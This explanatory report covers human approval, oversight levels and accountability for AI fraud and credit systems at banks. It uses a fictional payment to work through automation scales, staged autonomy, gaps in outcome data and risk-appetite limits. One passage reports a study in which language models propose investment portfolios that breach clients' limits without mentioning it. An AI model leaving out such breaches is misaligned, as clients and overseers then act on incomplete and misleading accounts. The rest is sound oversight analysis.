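# Human approval and accountability when AI systems recommend or trigger responses to risk

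## What these systems do and who is involved

Banks, insurers, public agencies and many other organisations use software to spot risks, such as a payment that may be fraud, a borrower who may default or a login that may come from an intruder. Some of this software only warns staff, who decide what to do. Much of it now also recommends a response, and some of it carries out the response itself. Human approval here means that a person with the authority to refuse an action agrees to it before it happens. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation has to explain the action afterwards and put right any harm. The person who approves an action is not always the one accountable for it. For example, a clerk may approve a payment for which the bank is accountable, and the bank is also accountable for payments that nobody approved.

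### One payment as a flag, a recommendation and an automatic response

Take a bank with a payment-fraud system that checks each outgoing payment and can release it, hold it for a while or block it. On a Friday afternoon a customer tells the bank to send £10,000 to a builder she has never paid before, as the deposit on a new kitchen. The invoice came by email. It may be genuine, or a criminal may have broken into the builder's email account and changed the bank details. The system compares the payment with her earlier ones and with past frauds, and puts the chance of fraud at one in five. (The customer is fictional and the sums only illustrate the problem.)

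In the simplest arrangement, the system only raises a flag, a warning that a case looks risky. The payment appears on an analyst's screen with its score, and the analyst decides what to do. If the invoice is genuine, the false alarm takes up a few minutes of the analyst's time and doesn't affect the customer, provided the payment isn't held during the review. If the invoice is fake, the flag helps only if the analyst reads it before the money leaves. If the system misses the fraud, the customer loses £10,000 unless the bank recovers the money or refunds her.

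The same system might instead produce a recommendation, a specific response that takes effect only if someone or something carries it out. For example, it might recommend holding the payment for 24 hours and ringing the customer on the number the bank already has. The analyst can accept this or override it, that is, reject or change it. If the analyst accepts and the invoice was genuine, the builder goes without the deposit over the weekend and may give the slot to another client, while the bank pays for a phone call and perhaps for handling a complaint. If the system recommended releasing the payment, the analyst agreed and the invoice was fake, the money is lost, as it would have been without the system, but a member of staff has now approved the payment and the customer can ask why.

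An automatic response is one that the system carries out without prior approval by a person. The system blocks the payment within a second, before any analyst has seen the case, and the customer reads about it in her banking app. A wrong block is worse for her than a wrong hold, since she has to start again, show that the builder is real and perhaps find another way to pay, and the bank may lose her as a customer. A wrong release costs the same £10,000 as before, but one mistake can affect more payments. An analyst who misjudges builders' invoices might get a few dozen wrong before a colleague notices, while an automatic rule with the same fault applies to every such payment until someone changes it.

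Whether the customer or the bank bears a loss in the end depends on the law and on their contract.

### The risk management cycle

Risk managers describe their work as a cycle. They identify a risk, assess how likely it is and how much harm it would do, respond to it, and monitor what happens, then use what they learn in the next round. In the payment case, the fraud score covers identification and the likelihood part of assessment, but not the amount at stake. A one-in-five chance of losing £10,000 calls for different treatment from the same chance of losing £20. The response is to release, hold or block the payment. Monitoring means finding out later whether the builder was real. The bank usually hears about a fraud it let through, because the customer complains, but it may never learn whether a payment it blocked was genuine.

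An organisation usually responds to a risk in one of four ways: it avoids the risk by not doing the risky thing, reduces it by making the harm smaller or less likely, transfers it to someone else such as an insurer, or accepts it and bears any loss. A bank that blocks a risky payment avoids the risk. If it holds the payment and rings the customer, it reduces the risk. If it releases the payment, it accepts the risk, even if the payment went through without anyone making a decision. An analyst reviewing a payment can't choose to transfer the risk, because the bank arranges that in advance for a whole class of payments, through insurance or contracts with other firms. The amount of risk the bank is willing to take is called its risk appetite.

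The cycle is slower in lending. The Financial Stability Board (2026), in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes a large regional bank whose models flag small-business borrowers with early signs of cash-flow trouble. (The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and the document is a non-binding consultation draft.) In 2022 the bank identified more than 95% of the small-business loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. Its staff then contacted the businesses and looked for a solution, such as a new repayment schedule. More than 80% of the borrowers identified as at risk avoided default.

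These numbers are good, but they aren't enough to judge the system. The 95% means little without a count of false alarms, because a model that raised an alert on every borrower would catch all the bad loans. Some of the 80% would presumably have recovered without a call from the bank. The alerts are flags in the strict sense, since staff chose the response. They had three months to do so, while the analyst looking at the builder's invoice has only minutes.

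The cycle also applies to the software, because a fraud system creates new risks as well as managing existing ones. The Financial Stability Board wants firms to have policies and processes to "identify, assess, monitor, and manage" the risks that come with AI. For the bank in the example, this means tracking how much fraud gets through and how often the system mistakes honest customers for fraudsters.

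### Where the person stands

A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, like an analyst who has to confirm every hold. A human on the loop watches the system and steps in only when needed. For example, a supervisor might watch a running list of holds already in force, with the power to lift any of them or stop the system.

Software that leaves the person on the loop, or out of it, is already on the market. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026) asked companies that sell AI to the financial sector how autonomously their products can run at most. Of the 143 that answered, 21% sold products that only recommend and leave the decision to a person, 29% sold products that act once a person approves, 26% sold products that act while a person can intervene, and 24% sold products that run with no person involved. Half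 of the vendors therefore sold products that can act without prior approval. The share was 60% among the 60 vendors that specialise in finance, which the Centre thinks may be because they build regulatory rules and risk thresholds into their products. These figures describe what vendors sell, and a bank that buys a product able to run by itself can still require an analyst's approval for every hold.

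The person's role is harder to describe when the system is an AI agent, which uses other software to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, an agent divides the goal it is given into smaller tasks, picks tools such as databases, and revises its approach after looking at intermediate results. A fraud score is a single calculation, but an agent working on the builder's invoice could look up the company register, compare the account number with the one on older invoices, message the customer, and then place or lift a hold depending on her reply. "Approve each action" then becomes ambiguous, because it could mean approving every step, only the hold, or the plan as a whole.

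One large international bank requires human approval at a different stage, before new fraud-detection rules take effect. According to the Financial Stability Board, the bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day from card payments, online payments and its digital banking channels. Its engineers then spent three months building an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and drafts rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. It also helped to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period of 2025. This comparison doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the agent rather than to other changes by the bank or the criminals.

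The Board calls this human-in-the-loop oversight, which is accurate for the rules but fits the payments less well. The bank processes millions of payments a day, and once an analyst approves a rule, it can apply to any number of payments that no analyst looks at.

### How many financial firms use AI agents

When the Financial Stability Board published its draft on 10 June 2026, Reuters (2026) also cited the Cambridge survey, in which 52% of respondents from the financial sector reported active adoption of agentic AI. How to interpret that figure depends on what the Centre counted.

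The survey counted a firm as an active adopter if the firm placed itself at the survey's "piloting", "scaling" or "transforming" stage. Of the 52% of firms counted as active, 29 percentage points were piloting and 23 were further along, so more than half were still running trials. The announcement from the Centre's university, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), more modestly describes the 52% as "already experimenting with agentic AI".

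The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026, of which 203 were fintechs (young, digital-first financial companies) and 149 were traditional institutions. Firms volunteered and reported on themselves, and the Centre warns that those more engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply. Fintechs reported more adoption than traditional institutions, 57% against 45%, so a sample with so many fintechs probably overstates adoption among banks and insurers. But 37% of the firms had fewer than 50 staff, and small firms reported less adoption than larger ones. The mix of fintechs and traditional institutions has little effect on the figure for agents beyond the pilot stage, which was 25% for fintechs and 23% for traditional institutions, because most of the gap in adoption comes from pilots.

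Estimates from other surveys vary. The Centre cites a 2026 survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA, in which 42% of financial institutions were using or assessing agentic AI and 21% had agents in production, close to the Cambridge figure for firms past the pilot stage. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports a much higher figure from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, which found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. Some of the difference may be growth, since the Cambridge fieldwork ended in January. But it seems more likely that respondents meant different things by "agent" and "deployed" than that the share nearly tripled in five months. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, similarly warn that claims of AI adoption should be treated with caution when there is no clear definition. Between a fifth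 and a quarter of financial firms probably had agents past the trial stage at the start of 2026, and the share has likely risen since.

A count of firms is also a poor measure of how much the software may do without human approval. A count of uses is better, and British regulators made one in 2024. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which reports a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used AI. But only about 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions, while 55% involved some degree of automated decision-making, according to The Stack's article on the same survey, *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. These figures are two years old and describe AI in general, so they are a poor guide to what agents do today.

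### The people involved

The provider makes or sells the system, and the deployer uses it in its own work. In the example, the bank is the deployer, and the provider might be a company that specialises in fraud software. A bank that builds its own system is both. Often another provider supplies a model that the system runs on. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of the financial firms ran internal workflows on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) from outside the firm. A bank may therefore depend on a company whose software it did not choose directly.

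Inside the bank, the system owner is the manager responsible for the fraud system from day to day, including its settings, who may change them and whether the system still works. The reviewer is the analyst who accepts or overrides a recommendation. The executive is the senior manager in charge of fraud losses and of how the bank treats its customers, and works under the bank's board. According to the Financial Stability Board, the bank's board should keep the use of AI in line with the bank's strategy and risk appetite. The affected person is anyone who bears the consequences, which includes both the customer and the builder. The builder may have no contract with the bank and may not know that a fraud system is why the deposit has not arrived.

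None of these people has all the relevant information. The analyst sees the invoice but may not know how often the system is wrong. The system owner has the error rates but does not look at individual payments. The provider knows how the model works but may never see the bank's data. If someone asks her to, the customer can phone the builder and find out in two minutes whether the account number is right.

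The £10,000 payment raises four questions for them. How did a score lead to a hold, and who decided that it should? Which payments should a person approve before anything happens? How does a board's appetite for fraud losses become a limit that software can follow? And if the payment was wrongly sent or stopped, who is accountable for the harm? The parties already disagree on the last question. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary accountability for harm from AI on the regulated financial institution, compared with 18% of the financial firms and 16% of the vendors.

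## How a risk warning becomes a recommendation or an automatic response

Several steps lead from the builder's invoice to a hold on the payment. The system collects data, calculates a fraud score, lists the possible responses, estimates what each would do and chooses one. A person or the system then carries out that response, and the bank records what happened so that it can check the system and train the next version. A bank can automate some of these steps and leave others to its staff.

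### The steps from data to outcome

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's talk on fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, describes a model that turns thousands of signals into a score for the chance that the cardholder will later dispute a payment as fraud. The signals include whether the country of the buyer's internet address matches the country of the card, whether the address belongs to a service that hides the buyer's location, and how many payments on the card failed in the past day. The chance of a dispute is not quite the same as the chance of fraud, because if a thief spends £15 and the cardholder never notices, the payment is recorded as genuine.

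The list of responses can be very short. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the online marketplace eBay that can only pass or block a payment, though it can do so both before and after the card issuer is asked to authorise it. Neither response would suit the builder's customer. A one-in-five chance of fraud is too high to release £10,000 without a check, but a block would stop a genuine payment four times out of five. Adding "hold the payment and ring the customer" to the list may help more than improving the score.

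The next steps are to estimate the effect of each response and choose one. Many systems skip the estimate and use a fixed rule to turn a score into a response. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a card-fraud system in commercial use that scores payments from 0 to 1,000. It approves payments under 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the payments in between, along with a few outside that range that meet special rules. Such cut-offs still rely on an implicit assumption about effects. Declining payments above 617 makes sense only if the fraud it prevents is worth more than the honest sales it loses.

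Execution can fail even when the choice was right, for example if the hold takes effect after the money has left or stays in place after the customer has confirmed the payment. The outcome is recorded last, often after a delay. In Manapat's account, a cardholder may take two months to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment, so Stripe leaves out the most recent 60 days of data when it trains a model.

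### Why a risk score cannot choose the response

A risk score predicts what will happen if the organisation carries on as it did in the past. To choose a response, the organisation also needs to know what would happen if it did something else.

Suppose two customers each have a credit card with a £5,000 limit and a 10% chance of defaulting in the next year. (They are fictional too.) Both would have used the whole limit by the time they defaulted, and the bank would recover nothing. It considers cutting both limits to £2,000. For each customer:

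expected loss under a response = chance of default under that response × amount owed at default under that response

The first customer has a steady salary and rarely needs the card. The cut leaves her chance of default at 10%, so the bank's expected loss falls from £500 to £200. The second customer had the same risk score. He is a decorator who buys materials on the card and pays it off when his clients pay him. With the lower limit he has to turn down work, and his chance of default rises to 30%. The bank's expected loss rises from £500 to £600, and he may lose his business.

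Lenders' usual argument for cutting credit limits is mainly about the amount owed. *Credit Line Management*, from the Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade body, explains that a cut stops a struggling customer from taking on too much debt and makes a possible default less severe. That is true of the salaried customer, but the argument leaves out the chance that the cut itself causes the default.

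Good evidence on such effects is scarce because a lender has to treat similar customers differently to get it. Alcaraz Prous and Seira (2025) report a large randomised trial of a Mexican credit card that accounted for 15% of all first-time formal loans in the country. Over 26 months, 19% of the borrowers defaulted. Doubling the minimum monthly payment, which a cautious lender might expect to reduce risk, raised default by 0.8 percentage points during the trial and then lowered it by about 1 point afterwards. A system that learned only from the first 26 months would have wrongly concluded that higher minimum payments increase default in the long run. Cutting interest rates by 30 percentage points lowered default by 2.5 points overall but had no effect on default among the newest borrowers.

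Without a trial, a lender can try to work out the effects from its own records. The difficulty is that past limits were not random. Customers with high limits usually have higher incomes and so default less, which makes high limits look safer than they are. Huang, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Causal Learning of Retail Delinquency*, correct for this with an estimate that has two parts. For each possible credit limit *d*, and averaged over all customers:

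estimated outcome at *d* = predicted outcome at *d* + correction

The correction is zero for customers who did not have limit *d*. For those who did, it is the actual outcome minus the predicted one, divided by the chance that a similar customer would get that limit. Customers who had an unusual limit for their income therefore count for more, because they give the best evidence of its effect. In tests on simulated data and on partly simulated data from a large online retailer that also lends, the correction reduced the error substantially. It can't help where the lender never varied its decisions. If every customer on a low income got a low limit, the records contain no information about what a high one would have done.

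*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) reports a field experiment in which students received reminders to renew their financial aid. Sending reminders first to the students least likely to renew did significantly worse than choosing students by the estimated effect of a reminder, perhaps because many of the least likely had already decided to leave. But *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that helping the people at highest risk tends to do more good than helping people at random. Choosing by effect could do much better than either, provided the estimates of the effects are accurate, which they often aren't. For a bank with little data on effects, it seems reasonable to start with the risk score and a few cautious rules, then vary its responses enough to learn what effect they have.

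### What a blocked payment never reveals

A bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was genuine. Similarly, nobody can observe whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid.

In Qu and colleagues' data from eBay's system, blocked payments with no known outcome outnumbered approved payments with a known one, 3.91 million to 2.06 million. A model trained only on the approved payments learns from an unusually safe group, because the previous system had already removed the payments that looked worst. Manapat describes how a team can retrain its model after a year, with the same method and the same amount of data, and get a much worse one. This happens mainly because the first model blocked most of the obvious fraud, which leaves the second with few examples to learn from, rather than because fraudsters changed their tactics.

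Counting every blocked payment as fraud makes the problem worse, because the system's mistakes then count as evidence that it was right. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated a fraud system trained on such records. The system appeared to wrongly flag 5% of honest customers, but the true rate was much higher. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) tested the equivalent practice in lending, using data from Monedo, an online lender that had approved some loans at random. When they treated all rejected applicants as defaulters, 31.4% of the loans that the resulting model would have accepted went bad, compared with 23.9% when they ignored the rejected applicants.

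The most direct remedy is to release a small random sample of the payments that the system would have blocked. In an example with invented numbers, Manapat takes a million payments, of which 100,000 score above the blocking threshold. The company releases 5% of those, or 5,000, and waits to see which are fraudulent. If 4,000 of them (80%) are, then about 80,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring payments are too. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below the threshold and went through, so the system catches about 80,000 frauds out of 90,000, or 89%. The company can also estimate from the sample that around 20,000 of the high-scoring payments were genuine, which it could not otherwise have known. When the company trains the next model, it counts each released payment 20 times, because each represents 20 payments above the threshold.

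The company can refine this method by releasing more payments near the threshold, where the system is least sure, and hardly any at the top of the scale. In the later calculation, a payment with a one-in-five chance of release counts five times, and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance counts a hundred times, so the company has to record the chance for every payment. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests also favouring payments where a mistake would cost little.

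Someone has to pay for the fraud that gets through, and Manapat imagines a risk team that sets aside $10,000 a month for it. Random releases suit small payments that the bank is ready to refund. A bank would struggle to explain to the kitchen customer that it let £10,000 go to a suspected criminal to improve its statistics, even if it refunded her. For large payments, it could hold the money and ring the customer instead, which usually reveals whether the payment was genuine without putting the money at risk.

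The alternative is to infer the missing outcomes from similar cases. Kozodoi and colleagues found that this helped only a little, with their best method lowering the share of bad loans from 23.9% to 22.1%. They gained more by correcting how a lender evaluates its model. Estimates of the bad-loan rate that ignored rejected applicants were typically off by 3.6 percentage points, and their correction reduced this error to 1.3 points. With a more accurate estimate, a lender can at least make a sensible decision about how many applicants to accept.

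In insurance, the missing outcomes are mostly among claims paid without question, because insurers confirm fraud only in the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes that insurers usually investigate the most suspicious claims but occasionally pick one that looks legitimate, so that they don't keep finding only the kinds of fraud they already know about.

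### Scales of automation

Engineers have ranked the ways people and machines share work for almost fifty years. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 for remotely operated undersea machines. The table applies the levels to the builder's invoice.

| Level | What the computer does | The £10,000 payment |
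|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The analyst reads the invoice and decides |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists release, hold, ring and block |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists hold and block |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends a hold |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The hold starts when the analyst clicks |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | The hold starts after ten minutes |
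| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The analyst gets a message about the hold |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The analyst can look the hold up |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | The analyst hears only about unusual holds |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The analyst has no part in it |

Automatic responses begin at level 6, since an analyst who was at lunch for those ten minutes hasn't approved anything.

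A single automation level is too crude to describe a whole system, however. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the card-fraud system with cut-offs at 500 and 617, software calculates a score for each payment, so analysis is highly automated throughout. The choice of action is automatic for about 85% of payments, and analysts make it for most of the rest. It is therefore better to ask who or what chooses each response, and for which payments.

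A more recent scale describes the person's role instead. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority commissioned and published in July, sets out a spectrum of five roles for people working with AI in retail finance. An operator uses AI as a tool, for example to summarise a customer's file. A collaborator works alongside it, perhaps to build a money-laundering case. A consultant provides guidance on request while the AI leads. For example, the AI might recommend loans to small businesses while underwriters guide it on unusual cases. An approver authorises key steps, such as filing a report that the AI has drafted after investigating suspicious activity. An observer monitors results while the AI acts within limits set in advance. Mills found that people were operators or collaborators in most early uses, and does not expect every use to reach the observer stage.

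The roles come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025). They argue that autonomy is a design decision and need not follow from how capable an agent is. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. A program that can only place 24-hour holds may be safe to run unattended, while one that can also move money and write to customers may not be, even if its judgement is better.

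Sources use the word "consultant" for different arrangements. The summary of the Mills Review says that at this stage the AI recommends and "the human decides", but its diagram shows the AI leading while the human gives guidance. Feng and colleagues mean the second arrangement, in which the user can comment and ask for changes but may have no way to take over directly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also sets out a different scale, on which the AI is the consultant and does nothing until a person calls on it. If a bank writes "consultant level" into its policy, two departments could therefore apply it in opposite ways.

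### How a system earns more freedom

A cautious organisation gives a system more freedom in stages. The software first runs silently alongside staff, then recommends, then acts after approval, then acts unless someone vetoes it, and finally acts and reports. Mills expects firms to automate more where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls where the sums are large or the customer has a lot to lose. The Review lets firms decide what role a person plays and sets no tests for moving from one stage to the next. Sensible tests would have to account for unknown effects and missing outcomes.

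During a silent run, the system scores real cases and records what it would have done, but staff don't see the results. The bank can then check whether payments with a 20% score turn out to be fraud about 20% of the time, and whether the system would have caught frauds that analysts missed without raising too many false alarms. The bank should wait for late disputes before judging the results. A silent run can't show what the system's responses would achieve, because nobody acts on them. Good results therefore justify only letting analysts see the recommendations.

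Once the system makes recommendations, the bank can test them by showing them to analysts in a random half of cases and hiding them in the other half. The system is useful if the half with recommendations has lower losses and fewer wrongly held payments. Where two responses look about equally good, the bank can choose between them at random to learn which works better. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the recommendations are good, since analysts may click "accept" without looking. Checking how overridden cases turned out is more informative. If the analysts were usually right to override, the system isn't ready for more autonomy.

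Letting the system act after approval adds the risk that it will carry out the action incorrectly. Before allowing this, the bank should test that holds apply to the right payment, start in time and end when an analyst lifts them.

Letting the system act unless an analyst vetoes the response is a bigger change than it looks, because silence now counts as consent. The change would be supported by evidence that approval has become nearly redundant, because analysts rarely stop a response that would have done harm, and that analysts use the time they have to review responses. The bank can check whether they use this time by inserting test cases with an obvious mistake and counting how many the analysts veto. If they miss most of them, the veto is not a working safeguard, and the bank should ask whether it would be happy for the system to act without one.

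The last move, to acting and reporting, requires a low error rate measured on enough cases. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even if a sample of 300 holds contains no errors, one in every 100 holds could still be wrong. To rule out an error rate worse than one in 1,000, the bank needs about 3,000 properly checked cases with no errors. It should keep checking a random sample afterwards and, for blocked payments, keep releasing a few.

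Each type of response should move from recommendation to automatic action at its own pace. A bank might let the system hold payments under £500 automatically while an analyst still approves every block above £5,000.

Moving a system back a stage should take less evidence than moving it forward, because waiting for certainty lets the harm continue. Reasons to move back include a rise in complaints or successful fraud, scores that no longer match outcomes, a new type of scam, or a backlog that leaves reviewers too little time. A new version of the underlying model is also a reason, even if nothing has gone wrong, because the bank gathered its evidence on the old version. Unlike a kill switch, which stops a system at once, moving back a stage keeps it running under closer supervision, which works only if the bank still has enough analysts to supervise it.

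Firms may also keep a system from acting on its own for reasons unrelated to its performance. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Mills Review, notes that a firm that can't say who would bear a loss caused by an outside company's AI agent is likely to demand human confirmation at each step.

### Results from systems in use

Published results seldom cover everything these tests require. Stripe reports that custom versions of its fraud model are catching at least 15% more fraud for early customers, with no increase in false positives. This result comes from live use, but Stripe sells the product. The false-positive claim also depends on how well Stripe knows which of the payments it blocked were legitimate, which is why the random releases that Manapat describes are important.

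The eBay results are more detailed, but they come from an offline test. Qu and colleagues used a language model to write the scoring rules from which their system learns, including rules for blocked payments with no known outcome. They tested the system on payments from April to July 2026. When the threshold was set to catch 80% of fraud by value, 55% of the money the system would have blocked was fraudulent, compared with 47% for eBay's existing score. At a threshold set to catch 90%, the share fell to 36%, so almost two thirds of the blocked money would have belonged to honest buyers. These figures exclude payments that eBay had blocked, because their outcomes are unknown. The improvement is large enough to justify running the system on live payments without acting on its scores, but it is not evidence for letting the system block payments by itself.

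According to *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning* (2025), the risk committee at a bank in Venezuela already uses a model's output in its analysis of credit limits. Despite the paper's title, this is closer to a recommendation than to an automatic response. The main limitation was the small amount of data. That is a good reason to keep the committee, because a bank that has changed few limits has had little chance to learn which customers would default because of a cut.

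## How an organisation's risk appetite is turned into limits a system can follow

Someone has to choose the limit, such as £500, below which a fraud system may hold payments by itself. That limit should follow from the board's decision about how much risk the bank will take. But the board's decision covers the bank as a whole, and the software needs a number it can check against each payment. Several people turn the decision into that number, and the meaning can change at each step.

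### From the board's statement to a rule

Banks take much of their vocabulary from the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). Risk capacity is the most risk a bank can take on before it breaks a constraint, such as regulators' capital requirements, the limits of its own systems and expertise, or its obligations to customers. Risk appetite is the total amount and types of risk it is willing to take within that capacity. Risk limits divide that appetite among business lines, types of risk and concentrations, such as lending to a single industry. The risk profile is the risk the bank carries at a given moment, which managers compare with the other three.

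The table follows the chain for payment fraud. The sums are invented.

| Step | Who is responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk capacity | The senior executives assess it | The bank could lose £60 million a year before breaching its capital requirements |
| Risk appetite | The board approves a statement that the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer develop | The bank accepts losses of up to £15 million a year |
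| Risk limit | The chief risk officer sets it with the other two executives, and the head of payments keeps to it | Expected losses on payments to new payees stay under £10,000 a day |
| Rule in software | The system owner writes it and the risk department approves it | The system holds any such payment with an expected loss above £20 |

The 2013 principles stop at limits for parts of the business, so the bank has to work out the last row itself. One way is to treat the limit as a daily budget:

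sum over all released payments of (chance of fraud × amount) ≤ £10,000

If the bank handles 500 payments a day to new payees, a cut-off of £20 in expected loss per payment keeps it within budget. This is stricter than necessary, because most payments have an expected loss far below £20. The bank can rerun last year's payments with higher cut-offs and choose one that would still have kept to the budget. The builder's payment would be far above any sensible cut-off, because a one-in-five chance of losing £10,000 uses £2,000, a fifth of the day's budget. The method relies on calibration, the match between the probabilities a system gives and how often fraud actually occurs. If payments with a 20% score are fraudulent 40% of the time, the bank takes twice the risk it thinks it is taking on them.

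Other standards use different terms. COSO, an American group of accounting and auditing bodies, defines risk appetite in much the same way in its 2017 framework, but uses "tolerance" for the variation in performance that an organisation accepts around an objective. ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, uses "risk criteria", which specify how much and what kind of risk the organisation may take. The Financial Stability Board avoids "tolerance" because authors use it with slightly different meanings. If a bank's instructions to a supplier set a "tolerance of 2% for wrongly held payments", the supplier could read that as a ceiling or as the permitted deviation from some other target.

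Some specialists doubt that risk appetite is a useful concept. Norman Marks, who writes about risk management, calls it flawed, though he accepts that many firms must use it. One difficulty is that a board can't foresee every opportunity that would justify more risk. The 2013 principles leave some room for this by allowing a business line a higher limit if the bank increases its capacity, reduces risk elsewhere or transfers an unused allowance from another business line.

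### Three ways to encode appetite

The simplest way is to put a cost on each kind of error. Let *R* be the cost of releasing a fraudulent payment and *H* the cost of holding a genuine one. If *p* is the chance of fraud, releasing the payment has an expected cost of *p* × *R*, and holding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *H*. Holding is cheaper when:

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *R*)

Two banks can agree on the risk of a payment and still treat it differently because they put different costs on a wrong hold. Suppose both use the same fraud model, give the builder's payment a 20% chance of fraud and set *R* at £10,000. The first bank puts the cost of a wrong hold at £500, so it holds payments with a chance of fraud above 4.8%, including this one. The second serves many small firms that could lose contracts over a late payment, so it puts the cost at £3,000. That raises its cut-off to 23%, and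 it releases the payment.

This formula treats one loss of £1 million as equal to a thousand losses of £1,000, although only the first might ruin a small lender. A firm can correct for this by giving large losses extra weight. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, use a standard formula for the sure amount that is worth as much to a decision-maker as an uncertain gain or loss *X*:

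sure equivalent = −(1/α) × ln(average of e^(−α*X*))

A higher α means more aversion to risk. With α at 0.01 per dollar, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38, less than its average payoff of $50.

A £50,000 loan with a 95% chance of earning £5,000 and a 5% chance of losing the full £50,000 has an average profit of £2,250. A large bank with α at one in a million per pound would value it at about £2,180 and lend. A small credit union with the same credit model but α at one in 40,000 per pound would value it at about minus £510 and refuse. However, directors would struggle to say what α should be. The formula also gives the same answer whatever the lender's current resources, so someone has to raise α after a bad year.

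A board may find it easier to cap the chance of a large loss. If *L* is the loss over a period, the cap takes the form:

chance that *L* > £1 million ≤ 1%

A value-at-risk limit restricts the chance of losing more than a set amount. *Agentic Trading* (2026) gives the example of a 99% one-day limit of $1 million, which allows at most a 1% chance of losing more than that in a day. It does not restrict how large those rarer losses can be. A portfolio with a 0.9% chance of losing £2 million passes, and so does one with a 0.9% chance of losing £200 million. The usual remedy is to cap the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, called conditional value at risk or expected shortfall. If neither portfolio loses anything the rest of the time, these averages are £1.8 million and £180 million, so a £2 million cap would allow the first portfolio and forbid the second. Both kinds of cap depend on estimates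 of rare events, for which firms have the least data.

A third option is to use fixed rules, which forbid an action whatever its expected benefit. For example, a bank must not release a payment to a person under sanctions. *OpenPM* (2026), a test environment for AI portfolio managers, turns single words into such rules. "Conservative" means at most 5% of the portfolio in any one company and at least 10% in cash, "balanced" allows 10% in one company, and "aggressive" allows 25%. Fixed rules are easy to check, but they sometimes forbid a good action. They suit legal duties and harms that no profit could justify.

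When a proposal breaks a rule, software can reject it or correct it. *BiasMix-Finance* (Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can write plausible investment portfolios without mentioning that they break a client's limits on risk, fees or diversification. The paper's software checks each portfolio against numerical caps and replaces a faulty one with the closest portfolio that meets them all. This works for investments because a slightly different mix is nearly as good, but reducing a forbidden £10,000 payment to a permitted £1,000 would make no sense.

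A firm can use all three methods together. The software first removes the actions that a fixed rule forbids, then those that would take the firm over a cap. It then picks the remaining action with the lowest expected cost.

### Why small actions need several limits

A limit on each action does not cap the total loss from many actions. Suppose a bank lets its system release payments of up to £1,000 without an analyst, and the system releases 5,000 a day. If each payment independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a mistake, the bank would expect five mistakes a day, costing at most £5,000 in total. More than 15 mistakes would occur on fewer than one day in 10,000.

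But the payments all depend on the same model, rules and data. Suppose instead that on one day in a thousand a faulty update makes the system treat every fraud as safe, and criminals notice. All 5,000 payments could then be fraudulent, with a loss of 5,000 × £1,000 = £5 million. The average loss is still at most £5,000 a day, and no single payment has exceeded the £1,000 limit.

A daily limit caps this loss. If the bank is willing to lose £200,000 in one incident and needs two days to notice a fault, then:

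daily limit = £200,000 / 2 days = £100,000 a day

This need not disrupt normal business. If payments in the group average £15, 5,000 of them come to £75,000, which is below the £100,000 limit. On the day of the faulty update, the system would reach the limit after 100 payments of £1,000 and pass the rest to analysts. The bank should add up payments over the past 24 hours, not from midnight, or a criminal could use up one day's allowance at 11.59 pm and the next day's two minutes later.

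The daily limit does little to protect an individual customer. A criminal who wants the £10,000 kitchen deposit could persuade her to send it as ten payments of £1,000, which would use only a tenth of the bank's daily limit. A limit of £2,500 per customer would stop the third payment.

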